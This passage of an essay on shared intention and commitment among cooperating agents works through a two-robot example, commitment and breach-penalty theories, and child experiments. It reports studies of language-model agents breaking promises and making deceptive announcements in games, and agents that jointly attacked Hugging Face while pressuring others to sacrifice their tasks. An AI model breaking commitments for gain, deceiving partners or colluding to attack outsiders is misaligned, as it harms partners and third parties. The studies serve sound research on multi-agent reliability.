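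Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that models learn to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible with users but unhelpful with a partner in another workspace. An agent may also lose track of what its partner said. The test was also demanding because the agents had separate workspaces, while human programmers can often look at a colleague's code before merging it. The models date from 2025, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

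The findings affect the value of B's message about the gate. If A acts on only half of the messages it receives, the message prevents an expected loss of 0.6 rather than the earlier 1.2. It is still worth sending if sending it means a loss of 0.1, but not if it means a loss of 0.8. B also can't assume its job is done once the message has arrived.

The successful pairs in CooperBench made their messages easier to act on by dividing the work and both confirming the division, assigning each agent exact lines to edit, or offering a choice between two complete plans. B could offer A such a choice by sending a picture of the locked gate and asking, "Shall we both go back to our parcels, or both meet here at two?" B would know from A's answer that the message had arrived and what A was going to do.

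## Changing or leaving a joint task

When B finds the yard gate locked, both robots have a reason to stop. What B may do is less clear if the robots can still move the cabinet but B has found something better. Suppose A and B have agreed to carry it by the long route at ten, for 4 each. At nine, another owner offers B a job that starts at ten and pays 7.

B may not need to leave the joint task. If the cabinet can wait until two, B can ask A to reschedule, take the job and still help. The decision is harder if the cabinet has to move at ten.

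### Grounds for stopping

The three grounds for ending a joint persistent goal (success, hopelessness and the loss of its reason) remove the point of continuing the task, so both partners will usually want to stop once both know. If A gets a better offer, however, the task is still worth as much to A as before. A partner can also release an agent, which removes the agent's obligation to continue but doesn't give it a reason to stop.

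The accounts of Bratman, Gilbert and Levesque and colleagues treat these grounds differently:

| What happens | Bratman | Gilbert | Joint persistent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| B learns that the task is hopeless | B has reason to drop its intention | B has to raise it with A | B drops the goal and must tell A |
| The reason for the task has gone | B may reconsider | B needs A's agreement | B must tell A, in the later version |
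| A releases B | Any promise B made to A lapses | Both agree, so B is free | B is free if its commitment depended on A's |
| B gets a better offer | B may reconsider, but may owe A something | B needs A's agreement | B must carry on |

The accounts also differ when both partners privately lose interest. In one of Gilbert's examples, two people walking to the top of a hill get tired halfway up and no longer intend to reach the top, but neither has said so. Gilbert holds that they still share the intention. On Bratman's account they no longer do, because neither has the personal intention that sharing it requires. The formal theory handles this case badly, as it does any other change of mind, because it implies that the walkers never had a joint persistent goal. Gilbert's answer is the safest for robots, because each can rely on the other until it hears otherwise.

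### When only one partner wants to leave

Suppose B wants to take the job and A wants B to stay. If B tells A at nine, A can return to its parcels and earn 2. The two robots then earn 9 between them, instead of the 8 they would earn if B stayed. If B fails to turn up without telling A, A earns 0 and they earn only 7 between them. A good rule would therefore let B leave in the first case but not in the second.

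Bratman's conditions for shared intention don't distinguish these cases, although he would probably say that B owes A something if B had led A to rely on it. A joint persistent goal keeps B working in both. Requiring consent, as Gilbert does, can give the right result in both if the robots bargain. With early notice, A loses 2 and B gains 3, so B can offer A anything from 2 to 3 for its consent. Without notice, A loses 4, which is more than B could gain. But A may hold out for nearly all of B's gain, and the robots may not have agreed by ten.

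### Who may change a social commitment

A designer can avoid some of this bargaining by deciding in advance who may do what. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) lists six operations on a social commitment. Each commitment has a debtor, a creditor and a context group, which includes both agents and settles their disputes. For A and B, the group could be an association of all the robot owners in the building.

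| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment begins | The debtor, often by taking on a role |
| Discharge | The debtor has done what it owed | Normally the debtor, by bringing about the outcome |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, within the group's rules |
| Release | The debtor no longer owes anything, without having succeeded or failed | The creditor or the group |
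| Delegate | Another agent becomes the debtor | The new debtor or the group |
| Assign | Another agent becomes the creditor | The present creditor, if authorised, or the group |

B can't normally discharge its commitment just by saying that it has lifted the cabinet. It could delegate the work to another robot, D, but only if D agreed, because no agent can commit another. A would then still earn 4, and B would be free to earn 7. In Singh's later lecture slides, the original debtor, here B, stays ultimately responsible, which protects A if D doesn't come.

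The group's rules could forbid B to cancel the commitment, allow it at any time, or allow it only under certain conditions. Singh considers these conditions as important as the conditions for satisfying the commitment, since arbitrary cancellation would defeat the commitment's purpose.

*A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) distinguishes cancelling a commitment before its condition is true from cancelling it afterwards. If B has to lift only once A is at the cabinet, B can cancel before A arrives without violating the commitment, but cancelling after A has arrived violates it.

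This difference resembles the one between early and late notice, but the cutoff can come too late. At five to ten, A may already have turned down its parcels and be on its way, and B could still cancel without a violation. The owners could fix this by changing the condition to "A has stopped taking parcels". They would have to set any penalty separately, because Telang and colleagues leave penalties to the organisation in which the agents work. An online marketplace, for example, may close the account of a buyer who doesn't pay.

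### Paying to leave

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) describes contracts that include a penalty for leaving. Either party to a levelled commitment contract may leave at any time and for any reason by paying the other an agreed sum. The higher the sum, the closer the contract is to binding.

Instead of setting a penalty for leaving, a contract could list the events that free each party. Sandholm and Lesser object that the parties may not know what could happen, that the list may become unmanageably long, and that sometimes only one party can observe an event and so can lie about it. If the contract freed B whenever it received an offer above 6, A would have to check that the offer was real, whereas with a penalty A doesn't need to know why B is leaving.

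Suppose the contract requires B to make up whatever A loses:

| What B does | A earns | B earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Leaves with early notice and pays 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 9 |
| Leaves without notice and pays 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 |

With early notice, B gains 1 by leaving and A loses nothing. Leaving without notice would give B 3 instead of 4, so it stays. B therefore leaves only when it gains more than A loses.

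Other penalties can give worse results. If B had to pay only 1 for leaving without notice, it would leave and keep 6, while A would end up with 1. If B had to pay 3.5 even with early notice, it would stay, and the robots would miss the chance to earn 9. A penalty that rises as ten o'clock approaches suits this case. Sandholm and Lesser mention rising penalties but analyse only fixed ones.

They also show that the right to leave can make an agreement possible. In their example, a contractor needs a task done and a contractee can do it, but each expects an offer from someone else later. The price in the contractor's later offer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and in the contractee's anywhere from 0 to 110. If they wait, the contractor expects to pay 50 and the contractee expects to earn 55, so no binding price suits both.

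Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with penalties of 30 for the contractor and 20 for the contractee. The contractor's expected cost falls to about 45.8, and the contractee's expected earnings rise to about 61.7. Both gain because each can still take an unusually good outside offer.

### Waiting for the other to leave first

These figures already allow for strategic behaviour. A contractee that ignored what the contractor might do would leave for any offer above 72.5, the price plus its own penalty. But if the contractee waits, the contractor may leave instead, and the contractee would then be free, pay nothing and collect 30.

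Let $x$ be the contractee's outside offer, $\rho$ the agreed price, $a$ and $b$ the contractor's and contractee's penalties, and $p$ the probability that the contractor leaves. If the contractee has to decide first, it leaves only if

$$x-b>p(x+a)+(1-p)\rho$$

The contractor leaves if it can get the task done for less than 22.5, so $p$ is 0.225. The contractee therefore leaves only for offers above about 87. If it is offered 80, it would get 60 by leaving and would expect about 65.4 by waiting.

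This can keep a contract in place even when both agents would be better off if one left. Suppose the contractee has an outside offer of 80 and the contractor has one of 30, but neither leaves, and the contractor pays the contractee 52.5. If the contractee had left, it would have kept 60 after paying the penalty, and the contractor would have paid only 10 overall. When each agent has to decide without knowing the other's choice, both have a reason to wait.

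The same thing can happen with the robots. Suppose each must decide at nine o'clock whether to leave and pay a penalty of 2, and B suspects that A also has a better offer. If B waits and A leaves, B can collect the penalty and take its own better offer, for a total of 9. If both stay, B earns 4. Leaving would earn B 5, so B does better to wait if it thinks A is more than 20% likely to leave. Before paying anything, the robots could ask each other whether both want to cancel, but a strategic robot might hide that it wants to.

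Sandholm and Lesser prove that levelled contracts can do at least as well as binding ones even when one party decides first, if there is a limit to how good outside offers can be. With such a limit, a high enough penalty makes leaving pointless. Their model also assumes that both parties know how likely each offer is, but robots with different owners may not know this.

### Language-model agents that break promises

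A penalty matters more if agents give little weight to a promise on its own. Tang and colleagues contrast the empty promises they studied with promises that an agent could keep but breaks for gain. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine language models break promises in this way, using six games with groups of three to five players.

The researchers assigned each model a public promise, told it what the other players had promised, and asked for its actual move. They counted the most common of five answers as its move. The models broke 56.6% of their promises on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

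An agent can sometimes break a promise without harming anyone. In the game Weakest Link, the group's reward depends on the lowest effort, so a player who promised an effort of 5 can save effort by dropping to 2 if another player promised only 2. When models could gain by breaking a promise, they did so 72.9% of the time if it didn't harm the group and 38.4% of the time if the gain came at the group's expense.

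That difference may suggest some concern for the group, but the two kinds of opportunity arose mostly in different games. The overall rate is also hard to generalise from, because the models hadn't chosen their promises, they had been instructed to maximise their payout, and the penalty for leaving, in Sandholm and Lesser's terms, was zero. The study shows that an assigned promise often doesn't restrain a model told to earn as much as possible, but it doesn't show how the same model would respond to a penalty.

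When they broke promises, most models usually didn't mention it in their reasoning. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is unreflective pursuit of payoffs, not deliberate deception. The omission is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning.

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents planned privately, took turns announcing a move and then made their actual move. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another. In groups of identical models, the rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Weakest Link to 98.6% for Llama-4-Maverick in El Farol, a game about avoiding a crowded bar.

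Some agents became more reliable with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive dish, although all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke all of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. Llama agents in a public goods game did not improve and broke 83% to 91% of their announcements throughout.

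How often agents break their announcements is a poor guide to who gets hurt. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke over 96% of theirs. The GPT agents announced cheap dishes but ordered expensive ones, and earned 2 each. The Llama agents earned almost 3 by announcing expensive dishes and ordering cheap ones.

A Llama agent did much worse with different partners, earning 0.02 per round in a group with four Claude agents, while they earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments while the Claude agents treated them as non-binding. But all-Llama groups ordered cheap dishes even after announcing expensive ones, so Llama may have ordered cheap dishes whatever the others said. In either case, the owners of A and B should test the two robots together before relying on an announcement, and agree on what it commits a robot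 to.

### When a task harms outsiders

A rule that keeps partners loyal becomes dangerous if it also keeps them working on a harmful task. Singh gives the example of someone who must lend you his car unless you are drunk. He also draws on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that keeping a promise is one of several duties, along with not harming others. On this view, B's promise to A still counts, but a more serious duty can outweigh it.

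Some harms don't require B to leave the joint task. Suppose the robots find, halfway along the long route, that builders have moved C's charger there and that passing it would cost C 3. If A and B give up, they each earn 0. If C agrees to accept 1.5 from each of them, they can finish with 2.5 each and C loses nothing.

If the cabinet would block a fire exit while people are inside, B should stop as soon as it safely can, whether or not A agrees. Bratman and Gilbert could both accept this. As with the raid on the village, they would disagree only about whether B still has a non-moral obligation to A. Even if it does, B can have a stronger moral reason to stop.

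B shouldn't have to pay A for this either, because a penalty of 4 would give B a reason to keep blocking the exit. But if harm to outsiders cancels the penalty, B could invent a danger whenever it gets a better offer. Sandholm and Lesser found this problem with contracts that depend on events only one party can observe. The owners can reduce the risk by letting B stop first and checking its claim afterwards. If B made the danger up, it would owe A the usual penalty.

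B may still have duties after it stops, because A could find another partner and carry on. A joint persistent goal requires B to inform A, but it doesn't require B to inform anyone outside the task. The designer therefore has to add a duty to warn the people at risk or someone who can stop the work.

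## Testing whether agents share an intention

Even if the cabinet reaches the new office by noon, the owners of A and B can't be sure that the robots shared an intention to move it. The robots may lift it at ten out of habit, because they lift something there every morning. One designer may have given both the same timetable, so that each would lift at the set time even if it didn't know the other existed. Or A may be using B as a tool, as it would use a motorised trolley to hold up the other end.

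Agents who intend to do something together can even succeed by accident. *Joint Guidance*, a philosophical paper, imagines two climbers, Alice and Bob, who have linked their harnesses and agreed to lean back on the count of three. At "three", both of them faint from nerves and slump backwards into the right position, and they descend exactly as planned. They did what they intended, but neither was in control. The paper concludes that partners in a joint action have to guide it as it unfolds, as well as intend it.

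A tester therefore has to disrupt the work, as engine trouble disrupted the convoy, and watch how the partners respond. Psychologists have done this with children too young to explain what they intend.

### When a partner stops

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, tested 32 children, half of them 18 months old and half 24 months. Each child tried four activities with an adult:

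- **Elevator:** one person pushes up a cylinder and holds it there while the other takes out a toy.
- **Tube with handles:** both pull on the ends of a long tube to get the toy inside.
- **Double tube:** one person sends a block down one of two tubes, and the other catches it in a tin can.
- **Trampoline:** both hold the rim of a small trampoline and make a block bounce.

Nobody could do any of these activities alone. The first two produced a toy, while the others were just games. In the third and fourth rounds of each, the adult stopped for 15 seconds and looked at the child without responding. The researchers reasoned that a child who had formed a shared goal with the adult would try to get him to rejoin.

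Every child tried to bring the adult back at least once, for example by pointing at the apparatus, pushing it towards him or saying "Man, lift it." But this is a lenient measure, since each child had an average of 7.8 interruptions in which to try. Warneken and colleagues also recorded what each child mostly did during each interruption. On average, the children mostly tried to bring the adult back in 22% of interruptions at 18 months and 38% at 24 months, a difference that could be due to chance. In the rest, they mostly waited, tried to do the task alone or lost interest.

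The researchers gave the same tasks to three young, human-raised chimpanzees, with a familiar person as the partner. The chimpanzees weren't interested in the games, and none ever tried to bring the partner back by communicating. Warneken and colleagues take this as evidence that the children's kind of cooperation is uniquely human. But three animals are a small sample for such a claim, and a chimpanzee may want its partner back without expecting a gesture to help. Other researchers argue that great apes do make joint commitments.

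The children's results can also be read another way. Carpenter (2009), in *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?*, points out that a child who only wanted to see the block bounce needed the adult to make it happen, so she might have been using him as a "social tool". However, almost all the children who got a toy out of the apparatus put it back at some point and did the task again, so they seem to have enjoyed the activity itself. This doesn't rule out Carpenter's reading, because a child can enjoy a game and still use her partner as a tool.

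### Before and after an agreement

Researchers can rule out the tool explanation by using games that a child can also play alone. Gräfenhain, Carpenter and two colleagues used such games in a 2009 study. In one game, pressing two levers made two toy rabbits hop up inside a box. A child could press both levers alone or share them with a partner.

In one condition, the experimenter invited the child to play, waited for her to agree and then played with her. In the other, an assistant told the child that she could play, and the experimenter came over and played alongside her on the same box. In both conditions, the experimenter then stopped playing.

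When the experimenter stopped playing, most three-year-olds who had agreed to play with her waited for her or tried to bring her back, while most of those who had made no agreement carried on alone. Children in both groups could have played alone, so those who had made an agreement don't seem to have wanted the experimenter merely as a tool.

The two-year-olds often waited or tried to bring her back in both conditions. Carpenter suggests that they may think anyone playing beside them with the same toy is playing *with* them, or that they may not understand commitments and simply prefer company.

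The two conditions differed both in whether there was an agreement and in how the experimenter played, so in a second experiment, with three- and four-year-olds, she played the same way in both. In one condition, the children invited her to join and she accepted. In the other, she just said she would like to play. After 30 seconds, an assistant began a more attractive game across the room. At both ages, children who had made an agreement more often acknowledged that they were leaving, for example by handing the experimenter their tool or telling her they wanted to go.

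This is better evidence of commitment than the attempts to bring a partner back, because a child who is leaving a game no longer needs anything from her partner. However, the experimenter also reminded the children in the agreement condition that they were playing together, which may have prompted some of the politeness.

In *Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013), three-year-olds either agreed to assemble a puzzle with a puppet or worked on their own puzzle while the puppet worked on another. Those who had agreed were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it when it needed help and take over its role when necessary. Some may have helped only because they wanted their puzzle finished. A similar motive could explain why a robot helps its partner with a cabinet.

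### Coordination without knowing about a partner

Language-model agents can succeed together without knowing that they have partners. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model short arithmetic tasks and a store for notes. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four could read and write in it.

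Two of the agents held halves of the same problem. In one run, the first had to find the sum of the digits of 861298, which is 34, and the second the sum of the digits of 659838, which is 39. Both had to report the product, 1326, but neither had the other's number. They could succeed only if each saved its half and found the other's. These are the results for nine models in the original version of the experiment:

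| Model | Valid runs | One of the pair saved something | An agent read another's note | Both of the pair were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
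| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and found a similar pattern, with two exceptions. GPT-5.4 mini read another agent's note in only 7 of 28 valid runs, and GPT-5.4 lost nearly all its runs to badly formatted replies. Success also depended on the wording of the instructions. With the second researcher's own instructions, both GPT-6 Astra agents were right in only 13 of 50 runs.

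The models differed mainly in whether they saved anything, rather than in whether they would use a partner's note. In 501 runs across both versions, a list of the store's contents showed an agent a note from another agent, and the agent then read it in 493 of them. When the researchers put the partner's half in the store beforehand, all four models they tested used it, including Gemini 3.7 Flash.

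Whether agents read each other's notes also depended on a routine instruction in the prompt to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's note in only 1 of 50 runs, down from all 50. The agents still looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, but didn't look again after their partner had saved something.

Abrahamsson and colleagues show that the notes caused the success. When they gave each agent a private store and left everything else the same, the number of runs in which both GPT-6 Astra agents were right fell from 49 to 0 out of 50. But they warn that this doesn't establish an intention to coordinate, for two reasons:

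- Agents saved notes about as often in a private store as in a shared one.
- Of the 381 agents from the pairs that read another's note in the original experiment, only 21 mentioned another worker or agent in their recorded reasoning. None of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because the agents could not tell at the start whether their store was private, so an agent that hoped for a reader would have saved its notes either way. The second is better evidence, although an agent's recorded reasoning can be incomplete.

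These agents coordinated much as ants do when they leave scent marks. On Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts, they didn't share an intention, because they had no plans about each other and hadn't expressed that they were ready to act together. A better test would be to tell an agent, in half of the runs, that a partner can read its notes. If the agent saves more in those runs, or labels its results so that a partner can understand them, it is at least writing for someone else.

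The experiment also shows that a count of how often agents read each other's notes can include accidental reads. With the second researcher's wording, GPT-5 nano agents read another agent's note in 17 of 50 runs. In most of these cases, several agents had used the same label, such as "calc", and one of them tried to look up its own note after another had overwritten it. Only 2 runs remained when the researchers excluded agents that read a label they had used themselves.

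### Giving up a chance of success

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew about one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

This looks like stronger evidence of a shared intention than the arithmetic experiment, because an agent that gives up its own task can't be using the group to complete that task. But some of the agents may have had little to give up, since a recruiter told at least one that it had no score to lose.

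i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University:

- Training has made models agreeable, so they give in when other agents keep asking.
- The models have learned from human writing, which is full of solidarity and self-sacrifice.
- Some training rewards a group of agents for a shared result, even if one of them fails.

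Rubin presents these as hypotheses and warns against assuming that the agents feel real solidarity. A tester could begin to distinguish between them by varying who asks and what the agent stands to lose. A merely agreeable agent should also give in to an insistent outsider, while one committed to the group should refuse the outsider, and should refuse a partner too if the sacrifice wouldn't help the group. A sacrifice is weak evidence of commitment if the agent gives up its task only when it has no chance of success anyway.

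These sacrifices wouldn't be a good model for A and B even if the commitment were real, because the agents were helping to attack outsiders. The pressure on volunteers may also have violated the agency condition if recruiters misled or exploited them.

### Whether a program can have intentions

All these tests check for behaviour that we would expect from agents that share an intention. Some people would deny that A and B share one even if they passed every test, because they think a program can't have intentions.

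On the functional view, an intention is anything that plays the role in an agent's activity that Bratman says plans play in a person's. If a stored plan guides an agent in this way, the agent has an intention, whether it runs on neurons or chips.

A designer could give A a separate rule for each test in this section, and A would pass them all without having anything that plays the role of an intention in other situations. The tester therefore has to use disturbances that the designer didn't foresee. It can also help to look inside the program, as *Goal Encoding in LLMs* does.

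A more modest proposal is that artificial agents can act jointly in some minimal sense without sharing a full intention, as in Butterfill's simpler kind of joint action. *Joint Guidance* requires each human partner to represent the other's task as well as their own and to have a sense of commitment. A robot can easily store its partner's task, but its sense of commitment is harder to establish. If commitment is a tendency to stay and to expect one's partner to stay, researchers can measure it by interrupting the task, but no test of behaviour can establish a feeling of being bound.

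Searle rejected the functional view. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book so well that his written answers pass for those of a Chinese speaker, though he understands none of them. By the same reasoning, A could process messages about "our" cabinet without intending anything. One reply is that A's symbols, unlike the man's, are connected to a real cabinet through cameras and motors. Searle answered that this connection only gives the program more symbols to process.

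Another objection, that A's goals really belong to its designer or owner, would also apply to employees, yet they can form intentions to achieve goals that somebody else has set. A better objection is that agreements create obligations, and it makes little sense to blame B for breaking one. The owners can deal with this by accepting responsibility for their robots' commitments, as they would under a contract with a penalty.

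The functional view is enough to predict what A will do. A reader who agrees with Searle can use the same tests and say that they measure dispositions instead of intentions. The dispute matters more for deciding who is to blame when something goes wrong, and testing the robots won't settle that.

### A test protocol for robots A and B

The experiments with children suggest some controls. The first test should use a crate that one robot can push alone instead of the cabinet, which can't show whether A treats B as a partner or as a tool. In every test, some runs should begin with an agreement and others without one. The times and places should vary so that a memorised routine fails. The robots should also swap roles, since a shared intention requires something of both.

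In one test, two agents, A and B, push a crate together. Halfway along, the tester makes B stop and ignore messages for a minute. In other runs, a motorised trolley takes B's place and stops in the same way. If A sends the trolley the same requests it sends B, A may only have a routine for restarting whatever has stopped.

One test is to **change the goal privately**. While the robots carry the cabinet, A's owner tells only A that the cabinet should go to a different office. A has to tell B, because B is still planning for the old destination. In some runs, the tester also tells B and lets A see this. If A reports the change in exactly the same way in those runs, its message doesn't depend on what B knows.

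One test is to offer B a better job. An hour before the robots are due to take the cabinet by the long route for 4 each, the tester offers B 7 for another job at the same time. The tester should also try smaller and larger offers. If B turns down every offer even when it has no agreement with A, it may be unable to consider offers.

**One test puts an outsider in the way.** Robots A and B are carrying the cabinet along the short route when C plugs into its charger ahead of them. Going on would harm C, while turning back to the long route would delay A and B a little. In some runs, C has a full battery and doesn't need the charger. If A and B turn back only when C needs to charge, they are responding to the harm and not just avoiding an obstacle.

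The table shows what each result would suggest about the three conditions of cooperation:

| Test | Condition | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner stops | No harm | A stops pushing before the crate hits B | A pushes the crate into B |
| | Commitment | A waits or finishes the job, and tells B if it gives up | A returns to its parcels without a word |
| | Shared intention | A asks B to resume or offers to swap roles, mainly after an agreement | A treats B and the trolley alike |
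| Goal changes | No harm | B learns of the change before it wastes much time | B loses earnings because A kept quiet |
| | Commitment | A reports the change and waits for an answer | A puts down its end and leaves |
| | Shared intention | A suggests a new plan and asks whether B's fits | A pulls towards the new office and leaves B to work out why |
| Better job | No harm | A can return to its parcels in time, or gets compensation | A waits at the cabinet and earns nothing |
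| | Commitment | B stays, asks for release or leaves on agreed terms | B takes the job and doesn't turn up |
| | Shared intention | B looks for a way to do both jobs | B plans the new job as if it had no plan with A |
| Outsider in the way | No harm | They turn back, or C consents to a payment | They block the charger |
| | Commitment | They continue by the long route | One uses C as an excuse to leave |
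| | Shared intention | They agree where to turn before either pulls | They pull in different directions |

A single run proves little. If A asks B to resume in 18 of 20 runs after an agreement but in only 4 of 20 without one, the agreement seems to make a difference. If A asks in 18 of 20 runs either way, it may habitually prompt any robot beside it, or it may mistake working side by side for working together, as two-year-olds perhaps do.

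The tester should also report the three conditions separately instead of combining them into one score. A and B might do well on commitment and shared intention in every test and still block C's charger. An average score would hide this harm, which A and B would cause more reliably as they got better at working together.
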